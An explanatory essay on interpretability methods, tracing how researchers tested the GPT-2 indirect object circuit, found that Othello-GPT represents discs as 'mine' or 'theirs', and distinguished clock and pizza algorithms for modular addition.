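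The signal about position could still reflect absolute position, the distance between the name's two occurrences, or rank. To test absolute position, the team patched in activations from sentences with longer openings, which shift every word but leave that distance unchanged. The logit difference went from 3.56 to 3.57, which rules out absolute position. The team expected most of the signal to concern distance, but these tests don't separate distance from rank, because swapping the first two names changes both and lengthening the opening changes neither.

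### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues found the circuit at Redwood Research. A largely different team there wanted a stricter and more uniform way to test such claims than designing separate experiments for each head. Their method, described in *Causal Scrubbing*, requires the researcher to state a hypothesis in three parts: a graph of the network's actual computation, a smaller graph of the variables she thinks it computes, and a correspondence between the two. The hypothesis determines which activations she should be able to swap without affecting the network's behaviour.

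Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, component B whether the second does, and component D whether at least one of those two does, while component C is irrelevant. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other. The same is true of D, but not of B, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first input. C's activation can come from any input.

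The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. It works backwards from the output, and at each component it picks a random input that agrees with the original on the relevant variable. A single run can therefore combine activations from dozens of inputs. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains, where 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is a baseline, such as its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. If the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the rank of the repeated name, the algorithm can use an activation from any sentence in which the repeated name comes second, whatever the name is. The heads also pass on the name itself, so the score should drop.

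Redwood Research tried the method on a small model that checks whether brackets balance. Two pairs of claims about the model scored 88% and 84%, but all three claims together scored only 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail. Redwood also tested a popular account of induction, the behaviour in which a model that has seen "Vernon Dursley" continues a later "Vernon" with "Dursley". A simple version of the account recovered only 35% of performance. After the researchers let information flow along several more routes, it recovered 86%.

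A low score shows that a hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, but not what to replace it with. The researchers came up with the extra routes for induction themselves. One of them reports that resampling has been easy to use as a search tool, by disrupting each component in turn, keeping those that matter, and repeating the search upstream. This finds where a computation happens, but someone still has to supply the variable for the smaller graph. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges the same limitation in a closely related family of methods, warning that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the real causal structure.

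A high score can also be misleading. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, so it would score rank and distance the same on sentences from a single template. It can also overrate a hypothesis that omits components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers. And it is unclear how high a score needs to be. A few months after publication, one of the developers wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the numbers. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, later described the method's results on the indirect object circuit as mediocre, and said its negative findings helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than toy models.

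### Swapping every pair

In its training material, Redwood warned new interpretability researchers that they would not measure what they thought they were measuring, a warning similar to Wentworth's First Law. It advised them to "maximize the number of bits your experiments are returning", for example by computing several metrics and plotting the spread of the results. In 2023 Variengien took this much further with a method he called input swap graphs.

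His introductory example is a processor whose program the researcher can't see. It takes two numbers, a and b. When a = 12 and b = 30, it outputs 12. The researcher takes one component's state from a run with a = 23 and b = 11, puts it into the first run, and the output becomes 13. That result has many possible explanations, so she takes seven inputs, swaps the component's state between every pair, and draws a line between two inputs if the swap leaves the output unchanged. The inputs fall into groups, and within each group b has the same last digit. She can reasonably guess that the component stores b modulo 10. The results fit a program that adds the last digit of b to a. She didn't have to propose "last digit" before the experiment, but she did have to recognise it in the groups.

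For a language model, the researcher chooses a component C and a set of n sentences. For each pair of sentences x and y she computes

G(x, y) = D(M(x), M(x with C's activation from y)),

where M(x) is the model's output on x. D is a measure of how far apart two outputs are, and Variengien used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of every possible next word. She converts small differences into strong links, uses a standard algorithm to find clusters of strongly linked sentences, and then reads the sentences to see what each cluster has in common.

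The number of runs grows with the square of the number of sentences. A hundred sentences require 9,900 runs for one head and about 1.4 million for all 144 heads. Variengien considered about a hundred sentences practical and found that enough for a task this simple. Testing one property of one head with an altered dataset takes only one patched run per sentence, so a researcher who already has the right property in mind needs about a hundredth as many runs.

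Clusters don't always correspond to the values of a variable, and Variengien gave three small programs for which they don't:

- The program returns a × b and the component stores b. If a = 0, the output stays at 0 whatever value of b replaces the original, so that input accepts a swap from any other, but the others don't accept one from it.
- The program returns the remainder when a is divided by b, and the component stores a. If b = 2, then 46 can replace 22, since both are even. If b = 10, then 22 can't replace 46, because the remainder changes from 6 to 2.
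- The program adds a and b and returns only whether the sum is odd or even. A component that stores the whole sum will produce two tidy clusters, odd and even, and the researcher will conclude that it stores much less than it does.

The third program is the most worrying, because nothing in the graph looks wrong. Variengien therefore trusted clusters more when the output carries a lot of information, since two different internal values are then unlikely to give the same result by chance. He also preferred variables with few possible values, which give large clusters that stand out from noise, so he usually limited his sentences to five names. When he replaced the full set of probabilities with the logit difference, a single number, the clusters for one name mover became much less clear.

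### Old findings, and one that nobody was looking for

Head 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero) is a name mover, so its role in the circuit is to copy the name that the model should output. As expected, its graph had a cluster for each of these names. The exception was a group of sentences about a bone, which were close together even though their answers differed. Variengien suspected that the model handles some of these sentences differently, but other sentences about bones behaved normally.

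When he swapped the same head's queries, which the S-inhibition heads affect, the sentences fell into two clusters, split exactly by whether the repeated name was the first or second of the two names. The S-inhibition heads' own outputs showed the same two clusters. Within each cluster, sentences with the same repeated name tended to sit together, and this became clearer when he reran one of the heads on sentences that all had the same name order. With one exploratory procedure, he had recovered both parts of the signal and their order of importance, findings that Wang and colleagues had needed six specially written datasets to establish.

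Variengien's clusters also suggest that the heads pass on rank rather than distance. One template gives "Then, Mary and John had a long argument, and afterwards John said to", with the two occurrences of "John" eight words apart. In the shorter sentence about the store, the word eight places before the second "John" is "Mary". If the heads passed on distance, swapping between these two sentences would steer the name movers away from the right answer, and the sentences should not share a cluster. The clusters instead depended on name order across templates of different lengths. Variengien did not test distance against rank directly, so this is only an inference from his graphs.

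Some graphs were no help. One of the weaker induction heads produced no pattern that Variengien was willing to interpret.

Variengien also tested a separately trained model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small. One head, which seemed to be an S-inhibition head, produced two clear clusters that did not match name order or anything else he had in mind. Reading the sentences, he saw that one cluster had male subjects and the other female. The pattern held with 88 names instead of five. He then went back to GPT-2 small, ran the method on more heads, and found that head 9.7 also encodes gender. Wang and colleagues had listed that head as a weak backup name mover and noted that it attends to the subject's second occurrence. Nobody had a reason to write sentences to test for gender, because it doesn't help to choose between Mary and John once the repeated name is identified. Variengien could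 not say how the model uses the information.

### Larger models and the tests that followed

Variengien next applied the method to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, which have about 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, compared with roughly 0.1 billion for GPT-2 small. Because he could not read every component's clusters by eye, he compared them automatically with eight properties he had listed himself, such as the repeated name, its gender and the order of the names. He scored each match on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. In all the models, some heads tracked the name to be output, and others tracked properties of the repeated name.

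Many components in the two largest models matched none of the eight properties well. At this scale, the method depended on a list of candidate properties, as a hypothesis-driven search does. But the clusters for unmatched components can be reused, so someone who thinks of a ninth property can check it without running the swaps again.

He then confirmed the findings with two further interventions. In the first, a version of causal scrubbing, he replaced activations with others from the same cluster, which should do little damage if a cluster corresponds to one value of a variable. This did less damage than swapping activations within groups of similar activations when the clusters were large, and about the same amount when they were small.

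The second intervention tested a bolder prediction. Variengien picked the components that seemed to pass on the order of the names, the repeated name or its gender, and replaced each one's activation with one from a cluster with the opposite value, so that together they would indicate "Mary" as the repeated name. In GPT-2 small, the logit difference went from 3.8 to −2.9, so the model now preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Three of the four models preferred the wrong name after he altered fewer than 3% of their heads, though none of the larger ones reversed as fully as GPT-2 small. Random activations in the same components always had a smaller effect, so the effect did not come merely from breaking the mechanism. Name order and the name itself had the largest effects in every model, so the result supports those two roles much better than it supports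 gender. It covers only sentences of this kind.

### How the circuit has held up

Other researchers have since tested the original circuit as a whole. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the sentences.
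- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter more than one from a random path added to it.

Two circuits that programmers had compiled directly into small models passed all three tests, but the indirect object circuit failed all three. We would expect it to fail the first, since it falls 13% short of the full model on average. It failed the third because it contains unnecessary connections, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect. They also ran a more forgiving test, comparing the circuit with random circuits of increasing size. It reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better even than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so although it describes the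 mechanism imperfectly, its success is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 87% score is less reliable than it looks because it depends on details of the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit again while changing those details. The score rose when they knocked out connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they used activations from individual three-name sentences instead of averages. It also fell when they knocked out components at every word instead of only where the circuit leaves them out. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with specific connections at specific words, had a median well above 100%, which means the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model did.

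The circuit's score also depends on whether a researcher averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the real data, along with a wide spread between individual sentences and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Plotting the spread, as the training material advises, would have revealed this.

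Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices have no correct setting, because the type of knockout partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their average over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select which one. Setting activations to zero removes that information too, so the circuit needs extra components to restore it. The distinction between predicting a name and selecting the right one also affects the model's measured accuracy. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of its sentences right, far below the 99.3% in the original work, probably because it scores the next word the model predicts, which may not be a name, whereas the older figure compares only the two names.

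The size of the circuit is just as sensitive to how much of the behaviour the researcher requires it to recover. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) examines an ordinarily trained model in which 1,000 connections recover 85% of the behaviour on this task, 4,000 recover 90%, and 16,000 recover 95%. A model trained to resist adversarial inputs needed only 2,000 connections to recover 95%, an eighth as many, although the two models' circuits were the same size at 85%.

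The part of the circuit around the S-inhibition heads has held up better. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) used a different method to rank the inputs to the name movers. The S-inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the name movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys, which agrees with the original account. However, automated surveys can miss some of these heads. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) found that this happens when a fast method scores every connection and keeps only the top scorers, because the heads work together and each has a low score alone. Using the fast method to keep a larger set of connections, then narrowing that set with a slower method, kept all four heads.

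The researchers noticed that something was missing only because they knew which four heads to expect. Many others now check their results against the published circuit in the same way. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls the task the most replicated in research on finding circuits, and tests its algorithms by measuring the overlap between their top-scoring heads and the published ones. This comparison has become less useful for testing AI systems that do interpretability research, because they may have read about the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which the language model GPT-5 describes the circuit's classes of heads and their roles, though it credits the work to the wrong company and gets some of the head numbers wrong. The published circuit is also incomplete, as the team's own search for missing components showed, so an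 algorithm that found a genuine 27th head would score lower for it.

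## Othello-GPT: a negative result caused by the wrong variable

A board game is a firmer standard for checking results than a published circuit, because anyone can work out from the moves which disc is on which square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello to test whether a model trained only to continue sequences also represents the process that produced them. They trained probes to read the board from the model's activations. Linear probes failed, and they concluded that the model does not represent the board linearly. Five months later, Neel Nanda found that it does, if the probe is trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

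### A model without a board

In Othello, two players, one using black discs and the other white, take turns placing a disc on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc may flip many times in a game.

Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move (the four centre squares start filled). Its input doesn't indicate which squares are neighbours, or even that there is a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a copy trained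 without any games that open with C5, one of four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The team hypothesised that the model computes the state of the board and uses it to predict moves. The alternative was that it relies on "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves. For each square, they trained linear and nonlinear probes to classify the contents as black, white or empty from the 512 activations at a given layer. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations and predicts the label with the highest score. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probes on the activations of a randomly initialised model.

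| Lowest error rate at any layer | Trained model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear probe | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The nonlinear probe did badly on the random model, so the probe was not working out the board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained model represents the board, but that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

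They then tested whether the model uses this representation. They took 1,000 positions, chose a square in each, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe reported a different disc there. They repeated this at five successive layers, because later layers also draw on what earlier ones computed before the change. (*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations that layers share to scratch paper, which many layers write on and read from.) If the model uses the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board. They did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position (illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed), compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach.

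### One square over two moves

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda pointed out that the model predicts moves for both players. The rules are the same for both, so if every disc in a position changes colour, the moves that were legal for Black become legal for White. He found that the model represents each disc as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move.

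Suppose a disc is on D3 and nobody flips it during the next two moves. Let m be the position of the activations along the direction that the model uses for this square. The value of m is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

| Disc on D3 | m when Black is to move | m when White is to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | −1 |
| White | −1 | +1 |

The disc stays the same, but m changes sign with every move. A linear probe for colour that reads only m has to treat +1 as black or as white, and will be wrong half the time either way.

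It doesn't help to give the probe the turn as well. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let the probe answer "black" when w₁m + w₂t + b is positive. To get the black disc right on both turns, it needs

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0,

and adding the two gives b > 0. To get the white disc right, it needs

−w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 and w₁ − w₂ + b < 0,

which gives b < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, even though m and t determine the colour completely: it is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A probe with a hidden layer can compute that product, and Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe did something of the kind. A linear probe for "mine or theirs" needs only the sign of m.

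The original error rates fit this explanation. Over the 59 moves the model reads, the board holds 34 discs on average. A probe that correctly identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would get an average of 17 of the 64 squares wrong, or 27%. The linear probes did not do much better.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) compared the labels systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. At the best layer, linear probes were 75.0% accurate when squares were labelled black, white or empty, and 99.6% accurate when they were labelled mine, yours or empty. The relabelled linear probes were also slightly more accurate than nonlinear probes for colour, which reached 98.7%.

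They also replaced the gradient descent with addition. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no intervention. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a similar result for linear interventions at individual layers, and suggests that the model develops and uses its representation of the board about halfway through its layers.

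### What the failed probe ruled out

The linear probe for colour tested three claims together: that the model represents the board, that it does so in terms of black and white, and that it does so linearly. The probe's failure showed only that at least one of them was false. Li and colleagues had good evidence from the nonlinear probe that the model represents the board, and they did not question the use of black and white, so they rejected linearity. Nanda and colleagues kept linearity and replaced black and white. They say their results don't contradict the earlier ones, and in a sense this is right, since colour is a nonlinear function of the activations. But Li and colleagues were wrong to infer from this that the model's own representation of the board is nonlinear.

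The original interventions were careful causal tests, but they could not have exposed the mistake. Changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "theirs" or the reverse, depending on whose turn it is, so the edit should work whichever description is correct. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only when a researcher applies the same direction on both players' turns.

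An easier check would have been to separate the positions by whose turn it was. Nanda found that a linear probe trained only on Black's turns was almost perfect, and that it also worked fairly well on White's turns if he swapped its answers. Without the swap, it would have got most of the colours wrong. That result is much more informative than chance-level accuracy, because a probe can be consistently wrong only if the activations contain the information. A researcher who splits her errors by every condition she can easily label may therefore learn that her variable is wrong before she has thought of a better one.

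Nanda and colleagues add that whether a representation is linear can depend on which variable the researcher chooses. They imagine a model of physics with a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is what appears in Newton's law of gravitation. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. The choice of variable also has practical consequences, since the better labels in Othello-GPT let researchers control the model with one addition per layer.

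### How Nanda found the labels

Nanda suspected from the start that something was wrong. He expected networks to represent features as directions, and he distrusted editing activations with gradient descent, which is powerful enough to produce an effect by an unnatural route. Chris Olah had independently predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing colour from an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg expected the representation itself to be nonlinear. The theory that features are directions gave Nanda a reason to look again, but it did not tell him which variable to look for.

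He began the search by learning to play Othello, then plotted whatever he could about the model. Some attention heads attended only to every other move, a clue he did not recognise at the time. He then took the first 30 moves of one game and changed only the last, which made C0 an illegal next move (he uses letters for the rows and numbers the columns from zero). He patched activations between the two versions and found that patching one neuron in layer 5 was enough to restore 75% of the difference in the model's score for C0.

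To find out what the neuron responds to, he looked at the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, in which it was most active. In some, D1 was black and E2 was white, and in others the reverse. He averaged the boards in several ways, and reversing the colours on every other move showed that the neuron responds when D1 belongs to the opponent and E2 to the player to move. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move. A few other neurons also made sense on the reversed board but not on the ordinary one. He wrote in his notes that linear probes might fail because the game is "turn based", and trained one probe on Black's turns and another on White's. Both worked, and their directions were nearly opposite. The main results took him about 20 hours.

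This was exploration on a very small scale. Nanda studied one pair of games and then one neuron, and he recommends depth over breadth to people new to the field. But he had not committed to a claim about what the neuron did, and his plots showed all 64 squares, so he could notice a pattern he didn't expect. Once he had a claim, he tested it with a different method on millions of games. The test had a yes/no answer, and it was worth running because he now had the right variable to test. In principle, Li and colleagues could have run it in their original study by relabelling their data, since the symmetry between the players is easy to see in hindsight. Nanda thinks he was lucky, and we can't tell from his account how often a weekend of similar exploration finds nothing.

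### Sparse autoencoders on board games

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without anyone choosing between "black" and "mine", so it might have revealed the right variable directly. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a similar chess model. They found that interpretable features typically describe the board relative to the player about to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned".

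The answer is therefore probably yes, but a researcher would still have had to recognise what she had found. Suppose she found a feature that is active exactly when the player about to move has a disc on D3, and compared it with the disc's colour over whole games. The feature would coincide with a black disc only about half the time, and she might have concluded that the autoencoder had failed. Karvonen and colleagues knew about this problem and avoided it by using only activations from just before White's move, when "mine" always means white.

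They scored each autoencoder in two ways, using a list of properties such as "there is a knight on f3". For coverage, they found the single feature that best matches each property, measured the match by its F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses, and is 1 for a perfect match), and averaged over the list. For reconstruction, they kept the features that were at least 95% reliable as signs of some property in 1,000 games, and used them together to rebuild the boards in another 1,000. The best results were:

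| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random model | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Together, the features contain nearly the whole Othello board, but single features match single squares poorly. One reason may be that some features stand for common arrangements of several pieces. Such a feature reliably indicates each piece in its arrangement but misses the same piece in other arrangements. An autoencoder trained on the random model got about half as much coverage as one trained on the real model. The linear probes did best, but they were trained on the correct labels.

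Board games are attractive for testing autoencoders because researchers know at least part of what there is to find. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge is incomplete: they wrote the list of properties themselves, so an autoencoder would get no credit for finding a real variable missing from it. If someone had run this test on all moves in 2022, with black and white as the labels, the best autoencoder would have scored badly because it described the model correctly.

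Results also vary with the autoencoder and the scoring. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite a 2024 report by Robert Huben and colleagues titled *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant advantage for its newer design on the board-game scores. However, *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* used autoencoders to study features related to disc stability, which it describes as previously unexamined.

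### One board or many rules

Knowing how the model represents the board doesn't explain how it computes the board, or whether it always needs to. Nanda and colleagues expected the model to compute the full board before the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, however, it often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the board representation in these positions changed the predictions (errors fell from 1.99 without the edit to 0.11 with it), so the model still used the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits contribute to the same prediction.

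In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues went further in a post called *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. A transformer with eight layers can't update the board 59 times in sequence, the way a person following the game would, so they argue that it combines many local rules. One neuron, for example, is active if someone has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, though later layers usually correct it, and it doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. Lin and colleagues also found 610 neurons that detect, almost perfectly, patterns that make a particular move legal. Switching off such a neuron in the middle layers usually had only a small effect, as one would expect if many rules overlap.

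These rules write to the same "mine" and "theirs" directions that the linear probes found, so they don't show that the model lacks a representation of the board. The dispute is about whether one compact algorithm computes the board, and Lin and colleagues say that they can't rule out such an algorithm operating alongside the rules. A commenter on the post thought that a collection of rules might be close to the best this architecture can do. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) continued the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron to express its behaviour as an explicit logical rule about the board. According to Cao and colleagues, it found that the neurons for trapping discs were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

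A more serious challenge comes from a second version of the model, trained on championship games. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues in which this version predicted a move after one sequence but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Li and colleagues had already found the championship version much weaker, with 5.17% of its top predictions illegal and an error rate of at least 9.4% even for nonlinear probes. It had less training data, only about 140,000 games, and its training rewarded learning the rules less because expert players avoid most legal moves. A probe's success on ordinary games does not show that the representation would stay accurate on unusual ones.

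Other recent work supports the claim that models trained on Othello represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models of different designs and found that they learned very similar board features. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained small models on several variants of the game at once. Linear probes trained on one variant could be used to edit a model's representation of the board in another variant nearly as well as probes trained on that other variant, so the models seem to use one representation for games with different rules.

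Cao and colleagues also studied the rules of the game, and labels again made a difference. Linear probes trained on labelled examples could distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and playing out of turn. The team also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how much the activations changed from one turn to the next. This method ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, or about 75% with the best of eight kinds of sparse autoencoder, compared with 50% for guessing.

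*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found that a transformer trained to solve Sudoku represented the puzzle linearly, but that the natural units of its representation were rows, columns and boxes rather than individual cells. Sudoku's rules apply to these groups, since each digit may appear only once in any of them. After Othello, researchers might reasonably have expected other games to need one variable per square.

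## Modular addition and group multiplication: rival descriptions of one network

One of Sharkey and colleagues' examples of a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect is a network that adds numbers on a clock face. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network, a one-layer transformer, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. To explain it, the team wanted to know what algorithm the network had learned.

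Although modular addition has a complete mathematical description, researchers have since given several different accounts of the algorithms learned by networks like this one and by networks trained on group multiplication, a more general version of the task. Each account is supported by causal evidence.

### Periodic patterns before a hypothesis

Tom Lieberum, who built a minimal version of the set-up, noticed that the network's internals were periodic. The team plotted how much one attention head attended to the first number for every pair of inputs, and the pattern repeated at regular intervals. The activations of single neurons also repeated, at other frequencies. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) stress in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that they had not predicted the algorithm and did nothing to encourage the network to learn it.

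Because of this periodicity, the team next used a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. They applied it to the embedding, the table that turns each of the 113 numbers into 128 activations. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had an appreciable size, and the rest of the network used only five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A forum comment on how to do such research uses this case as an example. It was a reply to a newcomer who had multiplied weights together and plotted the results without a theory, and had got interesting pictures but no idea what to ask next. The commenter recommends repeatedly forming and testing hypotheses, while warning against overconfidence in a wrong one. But when researchers don't know what to expect, as when modular addition unexpectedly turned out to involve trigonometry, they can apply a standard toolkit first and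 form a hypothesis from what turns up. The commenter calls this second approach valid but harder. The newcomer's pictures suggest why, because unlike the ones Nanda and Lieberum began with, they didn't point to a particular branch of mathematics.

### The algorithm and its tests

For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p, where p is 113. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

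- The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
- The attention heads and neurons multiply these coordinates and combine the products, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
- For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds the results for the different frequencies.

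Apart from the weight that the network gives to each frequency, the score for c is therefore

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here when c is the right answer. Take p = 7, a single frequency k = 1, and the sum 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 modulo 7:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
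| cos(2π(9 − c)/7) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The network never has to subtract 7, because going round the circle does it automatically.

With p = 113, a single frequency would leave little room for error, since the right answer would score 1 and two wrong answers would score 0.998. More frequencies help because their waves all peak at the right answer but take different values elsewhere. If the five key frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers next to it score about −2.

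The team then tested the description by deleting parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss (a measure of error) significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that should carry the sines and cosines of w(a + b) halved the loss, and removing those ten directions made the network do worse than random guessing. The improvements suggest that the deleted parts were noise or remnants of memorisation, so the tests are strong evidence that the network depends on these frequencies.

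The description also helped to explain grokking. The team measured how well the network did with only the key frequencies, and how well it did without them. They saw the new algorithm forming between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, well before accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when training removed what the network had memorised.

### Clock and pizza

None of these tests compared the algorithm with another that uses the same frequencies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found such an algorithm by changing the architecture. They trained one standard transformer to add modulo 59, and another with constant attention, which gave both numbers the same weight whatever they were. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, as before. But the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, has to multiply the coordinates of a by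 those of b. Attention makes that possible, because an attention weight that depends on one number multiplies information from the other. The network with constant attention could not multiply the coordinates in this way.

If a network uses the clock, a small change to the embedding of a should generally affect an answer's score differently from the same change to the embedding of b. Zhong and colleagues tested this prediction by measuring how similar the two effects were, on a scale where 100% means they always point in the same direction. The standard transformer scored 33% and the one with constant attention scored 99%, so the second network could not be using the clock.

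Their alternative, the pizza, averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. For a given sum, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the sum from the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which are easy for a network whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero, because two such neurons can give |x| between them. For one frequency, the score is

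|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The distance shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. With p = 7 and k = 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90, but the right answer to 5 + 1 scores only 0.22. That is still higher than the scores of the wrong answers, but a little noise could change that.

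The network with constant attention had this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues reduced its embedding to one circle, it got only 33% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Using three circles raised accuracy to 91%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. The standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

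The earlier deletion experiments could not have distinguished the two algorithms. Averaged over all pairs, the pizza's extra factor is about 2/π, or 0.64. Deleting everything except the key frequencies removes the variation around that average, which leaves exactly the clock's scores, scaled by 0.64. A pure pizza network would therefore pass this test, and its loss would also fall. Nanda and colleagues were probably still right about their own network, since standard transformers like theirs tend to use the clock.

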